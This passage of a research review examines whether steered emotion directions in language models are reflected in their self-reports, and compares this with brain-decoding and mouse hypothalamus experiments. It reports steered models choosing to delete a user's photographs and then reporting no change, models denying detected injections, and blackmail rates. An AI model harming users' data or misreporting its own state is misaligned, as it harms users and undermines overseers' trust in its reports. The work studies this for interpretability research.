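This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when steering changes nothing. Ferrara rescaled each random direction until the average disruption was within 3% of the pain direction's. A model that detected only a disruption in its output could then not use the amount of disruption to tell the pain direction from a random one.

The models almost never named the pain. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, the model never chose "pain". In the other, Llama chose it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone.

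Counting sadness and fear as well gives 108 conditions. In 106 of them, there was no trial in which the model named the emotion correctly with the state present but not from the text alone. If such trials occurred at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in 120 would be (1 − *r*)¹²⁰, which is 5% when *r* is about 2.5%. The data therefore limit the state's contribution to less than 2.5 percentage points in each of these conditions. The other two conditions had one such trial each.

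The state persisted until the model answered. At the last token before the report, a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy when the state was present. It reached 58% to 77% on the text-only transcripts, so the altered words explain only part of its accuracy. The steering stopped before the question, so the information must have reached this token through attention to earlier ones.

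Ferrara also trained a small set of extra weights to name the injected state from transcripts whose wording was identical in every condition. With these weights, all three models named the state correctly on all 40 new tasks. Without the weights, the models never named an emotion on the same transcripts, and their failure to do so can't be due to a lack of usable information in the activations.

But the training may have created a way of reporting that the original model lacked. When Ferrara trained models on six directions and tested them on five new ones, the models almost never named the new ones correctly with the wording used in training. Qwen always called sadness "pain", the closest direction it had learned. A model trained to report its states could therefore be perfectly accurate on the trained states but confidently wrong about a new one.

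Pain steering makes models write about guilt and worthlessness, and in Ferrara's check on Llama it produced no words for physical pain in any completion. This might explain why a model would not choose the label "pain", but the models could also have reported that something had changed, and they seldom did. The clearest exception was Llama at the highest dose, which reported a change in 8 of 120 trials where the text alone produced no such report, though it didn't identify the change as pain.

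Qwen2.5-32B reported changes even less often. Without fine-tuning, it reported in all 17,640 trials that nothing had changed. Across 2,880 trials with and without fine-tuning, it never named the injected pain, although a probe could decode the state and a trained version could report it.

In the smaller models, Ferrara also tried offering eleven options, forcing a choice between two, and letting the model describe itself freely. None of these produced reports of pain beyond what the text revealed. When steered towards topics such as the ocean at the two higher doses, Llama chose the right topic in 88% to 97% of forced choices. It did equally well from the text alone, because its answers had drifted onto the topic, so without the text-only control its accuracy would have looked like excellent introspection.

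### Asking while the steering is on

In these experiments, the steering stopped before the question. People may remember a headache after it has passed, but they can report it better while it hurts. Ferrara therefore kept the steering vector active throughout the question and the answer. At about the dose used in the original button task, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B named pain in 1.9% of reports, and the other models never did.

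At the highest dose, the models often abandoned the format and wrote despairing prose, which another language model had to classify. Llama now named pain in 37.8% of reports. When Ferrara asked the same steered model to judge the tone of a neutral passage by someone else, it found pain there in 38.3% of trials. Because the steering had the same effect on judgments of a text unrelated to the model, the self-reports don't show awareness of a state.

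Sadness and fear gave somewhat more positive results. In 6 of 20 conditions, the steered model attributed the emotion to itself more often than to the neutral passage. For example, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and 7.5% of judgements of the passage. In two other conditions, the difference was reversed. Some states may therefore affect self-reports more readily than pain does, but not reliably enough for an answer to show which state is present.

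To compare self-report with visible tone, Ferrara also showed the answers steered towards pain at the highest dose to the same models without steering, presenting the answers as someone else's writing. The models recognised pain in 15% to 79% of the answers, depending on the model. When they read their own altered answers and had to report on themselves, they named pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials. The answers thus often contained evidence of pain that the models did not apply to themselves. An outside reader can learn more about a strongly steered model from the tone of its work than from asking it how it feels.

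Ferrara then repeated the choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a lamp. The table combines the results. Its first column of percentages shows how often the models named pain when steered at the lower dose, and "fine-tuned" means the model's stock denials have been removed.

| Model | Names pain | Probe separates pain from sadness | Deletes photos: no steering | Deletes photos: pain | Deletes photos: sadness |
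|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 100% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 99–100% | 1.7% | 44.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 1.9% | 98–99% | 1.7% | 29.5% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 0% | 100% | 0% | 83.4% | 15.8% |

The columns come from separate tests, but in the version with relief buttons Ferrara also asked for a report right after each choice. In Qwen2.5-32B without fine-tuning, none of the 373 harmful choices under pain steering was followed by a report of pain or of any change. The harmful choices depended strongly on which button the prompt described first, so their rate is a poor measure of the state's strength, but the absence of reports does not depend on that rate.

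After a harmful choice, the smaller Qwen model named pain in 15.2% of cases when it reread the transcript without steering, and in 5.8% when Ferrara restored the injected state. The transcript itself can suggest this answer because the button descriptions mention pain. The injected state was not the reason for these reports, so an observer would be wrong to count them as signs of it.

### More positive results on introspection

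Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), which Ferrara cites, found that production models sometimes notice and identify a concept that researchers have injected into their activations. Lindsey studied different models, and most of the concepts injected in such work are not emotions, so the two sets of results are compatible. Ferrara notes that models larger than 32 billion parameters have yet to be tested for pain. An occasional correct report shows that the ability exists in some form, but a model that reports a state only sometimes will often fail to report it when it is present, so we can't conclude that a state is absent because the model doesn't report it.

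Later studies, which Ferrara also summarises, examine separate parts of this ability. Lederman and Mahowald found that open models detect that something is unusual more readily than they identify what it is, as Llama did at the highest dose of pain. Hahami and colleagues found that steering can make Llama-3.1-8B more inclined to answer yes to any question, which would look like detection unless the test included questions whose correct answer was no. Macar and colleagues traced detection to features that carry evidence of an injection and suppress the features that produce a default "no". They found that this mechanism emerges from preference optimisation, the training stage at which the hidden states in Berg and Kaiser's study began to affect choices.

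The closest precedent for a model that has a detectable state but doesn't report it comes from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), again in Ferrara's summary. Qwen2.5-32B denied in its answers that anyone had injected a concept. The researchers then used a logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from activations to word scores at earlier layers, and found signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. A model may therefore deny an injection that it had partly registered earlier in its computation.

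In Ferrara's experiment, a probe could still decode the injected condition at the last layer, with 99.5% accuracy in Llama and 84% in Qwen2.5-7B. But injecting the pain direction in Llama changed the log probability of the "pain" option by only −0.01. Injecting the ocean direction raised that of the "ocean" option by 2.22, making it about nine times as likely, though this figure includes the effect of the altered text. A state can therefore be decodable even at the last layer without making the matching word more likely.

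### Emotional words without a matching state

Models also make emotional statements when nobody has injected anything. In Ferrara's sham runs, Qwen2.5-7B chose "calm" as the best description of itself 41% of the time. Steering towards calm raised this to 85%, but the text alone had the same effect. When the model completed the phrase "Right now I feel" in sham runs, a judge classified 90% of the completions as something other than a normal state.

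A model may still have an emotional state of its own during a sham run, since the conversation can also produce a "calm" reading. In one transcript that Sofroniew and colleagues examined, that reading was high on Claude's restrained reply to an excited user. The model answers "calm" too often in sham runs for that answer to indicate that someone has changed its state.

Denials can be just as uninformative. Tagliabue and colleagues sampled eight replies from Qwen2.5-32B about its own state before fine-tuning, and all eight gave a version of "I don't have feelings or emotions". After fine-tuning, none did. In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B began choosing "a pattern with no emotional character" after the same training when asked about an injected pattern, and did so in 90% to 96% of trials in every condition, including sham. Training can change what a model says about its feelings without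 making the answer depend on its state. A stock denial is therefore weak evidence that a state is absent, and removing the denial through training doesn't show that the model's new answers report a real state.

Emotional words may also match a state that the model attributes to a character. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that pain steering might make the model play a character in pain. One of their tests also found vivid language without the behaviour that usually goes with pain. Llama-3.1-8B, steered with the pain direction, described "a crushing, oppressive force that threatens to consume me", but in 1,399 steered turns it never used an available tool that would have removed the steering. The prompt didn't say what the tool did, which may explain why the model never used it. Even so, the description alone would have been a misleading guide to the model's behaviour.

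A calm tone can also accompany an active emotion direction in ordinary runs, so it is poor evidence that emotion directions are inactive. In one coding session, Claude noted in a businesslike way how much of its token allowance it had used ("We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient"), and Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" reading rose there. In another transcript, a user asked for ways to keep young, low-income players spending on a game of chance. The "angry" reading was high while the assistant listed the harms in measured language and was lower once it refused.

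The deflection directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found, which respond to concealed emotion, make this comparison harder to interpret. A high "anger deflection" reading on a polite email doesn't necessarily show that the assistant is angry, because a model has to represent concealment to write any scene in which someone hides their anger, whether that is the assistant, the user or a character. The reading would still give an overseer good reason to examine the email more closely. But steering with deflection directions had little effect on the rate of blackmail, so the reading alone wouldn't show that anger contributed to a threat.

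## Recordings and stimulation in animal and human brains

Neuroscientists decoded emotions from brain scans before anyone tried it with language models. They can ask people how they feel, and people's answers are a better check on a decoder than a language model's answers. But a match between a decoder's output and a person's report doesn't show that the brain uses the decoded information.

### Emotions in brain scans

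*Decoding the Nature of Emotion in the Brain* (Kragel and LaBar, 2016) recounts how researchers turned to studying patterns of activity spread over many brain regions after largely failing to find a separate place for each emotion. Most of this work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

In *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*, Kragel, Knodt and colleagues (2016) used a classifier for six emotions and a neutral state, built from earlier scans of people who watched films and listened to instrumental music. To score fear, they multiplied the activity at each point in the brain by a weight and added up the results. This is the same calculation as projecting a language model's activations onto an emotion direction.

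They tested the classifier on 21 people who lay in the scanner with nothing to watch or hear. After rests of at least 30 seconds, a screen appeared and each person moved a cursor to show how they felt. From the ten seconds of activity before each rating, the classifier chose the reported state 27.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for chance agreement. (Chance is higher than one in seven because some states came up more often than others.)

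The margin is small, but the test rules out an explanation that affects most decoding studies. No film was playing, so features of a film couldn't have produced both the brain activity and the report. Kragel and colleagues conclude that the classifier tracks "information of functional significance", which goes further than their evidence. A worrying thought could produce both a report of fear and the pattern the classifier detects, even if the pattern had no further effect.

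Other studies report better accuracy. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* combined results from many published experiments and identified which of five emotions each experiment had studied. Its accuracy averaged 66%, where chance is 20%, and ranged from 43% for anger to 86% for fear. In *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*, Kassam, Markey and colleagues (2013) asked method actors to make themselves feel nine emotions, including envy and pride. Their classifier could identify an actor's emotion when trained on other people's scans, and it also worked when the researchers induced the emotion in a different way.

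In most such studies, researchers choose the emotion categories first. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes how they then pick films or music that should produce typical cases of each category, and train a classifier to tell the cases apart. The classifier may succeed even if the brain doesn't divide emotions in the same way. Likewise, Anthropic's 171 emotion words may not match how the model divides emotions.

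### The decoder's dictum

Many neuroscientists interpret such results using what Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call the "decoder's dictum" in *Decoding the Brain*. The dictum holds that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

The dictum seems reasonable because a neuron that receives signals from many others can weight and combine them much as a linear classifier does. If a linear classifier can decode fear from a region's activity, a neuron that receives signals from that region could apparently do so too. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers may resemble neurons in this way and still be "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference that separates the experimenter's conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

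Neuroscientists already know a lot about what each visual region does, so they can check decoding results against that knowledge. Most neurons in area MT respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do. Yet one fMRI study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65% from MT. Decoding can also fail in a region that does represent the information. In macaques, recordings from single neurons show that certain regions strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but researchers could not decode this from fMRI of the same regions.

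Some of this trouble is specific to fMRI, because each measurement averages over a block of tissue more than two millimetres across. Researchers who study a language model avoid this problem because they can record every activation exactly. But their classifiers can just as easily rely on any information that predicts the emotion label, whether or not the model uses it.

Comparing decoding with behaviour gives somewhat better evidence that the brain uses the decoded information. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people judged shapes while in a scanner. The researchers could decode a shape's category from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly, but from a later area only when the answer was correct. This suggests that the answer depends on the later area. Ritchie and colleagues consider such evidence valuable but insufficient, because a region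 can carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses. They would prefer to use a psychological model to predict behaviour from the structure of the activity. For example, patterns further from a classifier's boundary should go with faster responses, as studies of object recognition have found. Successful predictions make a coincidence less likely, but the evidence is still observational.

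### Emotions defined by their effects

On a functional view of emotion, a state is an emotion partly because of its effects, so identifying one requires causal evidence. The neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed studying emotions in different species as internal states with recognisable properties, such as that they persist after the event that caused them and can vary in intensity. Researchers can look for these properties without first settling whether a mouse feels anything.

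Zare summarises a similar, later account by Adolphs and Andler, who characterise emotions as central states with systematic causal relations to perception, cognition, behaviour and other internal states. Zare adds that a pattern with no effects would not be an emotion in this sense, so a decoder could match people's reports perfectly without having found an emotion.

### A trough in the mouse hypothalamus

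Researchers can both record and change a mouse's aggressive state. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (Hashikawa et al., 2017) reviews evidence that aggression depends on the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and especially on a small part of it called the VMHvl. Some of the evidence comes from optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then use light to switch them on or off. Activating a particular group of VMHvl neurons makes a mouse attack, and silencing them blocks natural attacks.

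Researchers therefore knew that these neurons affected behaviour before they understood what the neurons' activity encoded. Recordings during fights were puzzling because very few of the neurons were active specifically during attacks. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked instead for a pattern across the whole group. They used recordings from six male mice as each interacted with a male intruder, with neural activity measured by a protein that glows when a neuron is active.

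They fitted a model that reduces the activity to seven or eight dimensions and estimates how quickly activity along each one dies away. Without further input, activity *x* along a dimension falls roughly as

*x*(*t*) = *x*(0)*e*^(−*t*/*τ*),

where *τ* is the time constant. If *τ* is 100 seconds, 82% of the activity remains after 20 seconds. If *τ* is 5 seconds, only 2% remains. In the mice, one dimension had a time constant of more than 50 seconds, much longer than any of the others.

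This slow dimension creates a line attractor, which behaves like a ball in a long trough with steep sides and a nearly level floor. A ball pushed along the floor stays about where the push left it, but one pushed up a side rolls back down. The ball's position along the trough can therefore store a quantity, such as the total of all the pushes so far. In the mouse, the equivalent of the floor slopes slightly, so the activity drifts back over tens of seconds once the intruder has gone.

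The position along the line rose as the encounter escalated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting (a milder form of aggression), and 0.82 during attack. It stayed high in the pauses between attacks, so it didn't simply reflect the mouse's movements. Among 14 mice, those that spent more time attacking tended to have longer time constants (*r*² = 0.77).

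Nair and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish attack from sniffing. The direction it found accounted for 0.3% of the variance in neural activity, compared with 19.5% for the slow dimension. So a decoder can separate two behaviours using a direction that explains very little of the neural activity.

Decoding aggression from neural activity does not show that the activity causes it. For example, a neighbouring region, the MPOA, contains neurons that respond strongly during attacks, but Nair and colleagues know of no evidence that these neurons help cause aggression. Stimulating neurons of the same broad type there produces mating behaviour.

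Finding a line attractor doesn't identify the emotion. Nair and colleagues found another in the VMHvl when male mice mated, involving mostly different neurons. Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, found one in the same region in females. A line attractor describes how a quantity persists, and researchers have to work out from behaviour what the quantity is.

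The recordings also didn't show what made the activity persist. The VMHvl might sustain it alone, or it might be following a slowly changing signal from another region or from the senses. Nair and colleagues said that only direct manipulation of the neurons could distinguish these possibilities.

### Pushing the activity along the line

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues carried out that experiment in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024). A mouse can't fight while its head is held still under a microscope, as the experiment required, so they let it watch other mice fight. Tests in freely moving mice had shown that watching and fighting produce similar line attractors, with about 70% of the contributing neurons in common.

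While the mouse watched, the researchers fitted the same type of model and identified the neurons that contributed most to the slow dimension and to a faster one that responded briefly when an intruder appeared. They then removed the other mice and used focused light to activate five chosen neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

| Neurons stimulated | What happened after each pulse |
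|---|---|
| Slow dimension | Activity stayed above its starting level and built up over successive pulses, levelling off after the third |
| Fast dimension | Activity left the line briefly, then returned close to where it had been |
| Slow dimension, then fast | Activity returned to the point that the slow-dimension pulses had reached |
| Neither dimension | No activity appeared along either dimension |

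The combined test provides the strongest evidence. After the disturbance, the activity returned to its new position, as a ball would in a trough. If the neurons calmed down after any disturbance, the activity would have returned to its original baseline.

Activating slow-dimension neurons necessarily raises the reading along that dimension, as steering does in a language model, so the evidence comes from activity after the light went off and from neurons the light had not targeted. Vinograd and colleagues found the same build-up in other slow-dimension neurons, even after excluding all those within 50 micrometres of a target. Activating a single slow-dimension neuron raised activity in others of its kind but had little effect on the fast-dimension neurons.

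The neurons therefore seem to sustain the activity through their connections with each other. In eight mice, the stronger these connections were, the more slowly activity decayed along the line (*r*² = 0.87). In computer simulations with connections as dense as those in the mice, slow chemical signals lasting about 20 seconds could reproduce the observed persistence, but fast signals between neurons could not.

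The activity persisted with no other mice present, so it can't be just an ongoing response to a fight. Decoding could not rule that out. These results also show that the VMHvl can accumulate brief inputs and hold the result.

### The missing link to behaviour

The experiment did not show that moving the activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive. Vinograd and colleagues saw no overt change in behaviour when they stimulated either set of neurons, but this result is hard to interpret because the mice's heads were held still, so they couldn't attack.

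Earlier experiments make an effect on aggression plausible. When researchers stimulated VMHvl neurons with increasingly strong light, mice went from sniffing to mounting to attacking, the same order in which these behaviours appear along the line. But those experiments activated a broad group of neurons, only about a fifth of which contribute to the slow dimension, so the other neurons might have triggered the attacks. A more direct test would stimulate slow-dimension neurons in a freely moving mouse, introduce an intruder after the light goes off, and measure how soon the mouse attacks. Stimulating fast-dimension neurons would be a good control.

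Vinograd and colleagues also suggest that stronger connections might underlie greater aggressiveness, because more aggressive mice have more persistent activity and mice with more persistent activity have stronger connections. If both correlations came from the same mice under the same conditions, the correlation between connection strength and aggressiveness would have to be at least 0.65. But one correlation comes from mice that were fighting and the other from different mice that were watching, so this minimum doesn't apply.

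On the functional view, the experiments provide good causal evidence of persistence, but the evidence that this particular activity drives behaviour is still mostly correlational.

### Steering a brain and steering a transformer

Zare cites the mouse experiment as a precedent for testing emotional states by disturbing them, but says it isn't evidence of a similar mechanism in language models. The experiment is useful mainly for how the researchers chose the disturbance. They selected neurons using recordings made in nearly the same setting, then used light to raise the neurons' activity to levels similar to those during the observed fight. Directions built from stories may not match any state that occurs in coding sessions, so researchers could follow the mouse design by deriving the direction from unsteered coding sessions and matching the size of the change to the readings there. Matching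 the overall level still wouldn't make the disturbance realistic in every respect, because five neurons firing in step to pulses of light is not natural.

The comparison is less helpful for persistence. The VMHvl is a recurrent network, so its neurons can keep one another active after the input ends. A transformer doesn't need to keep an emotion active because it can retrieve earlier information from its cache. This is how steering that had already stopped could affect the choice in Berg and Kaiser's zone experiment, and how an earlier emotion could influence Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a lasting emotional state.

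It is not known whether such influences build up in a language model as they do in the mouse. Berg and Kaiser steered on all six visits to a zone. Researchers could instead vary the number of steered visits, keep the words the same, and see whether the later choice shifts further with each added one. It might not, because the weights in an attention step add up to 1, so a single step averages over earlier tokens instead of summing them. If the effect did build up, researchers could delete the stored keys and values for the steered visits. Any remaining effect would have to come from later tokens that the steering had already influenced.
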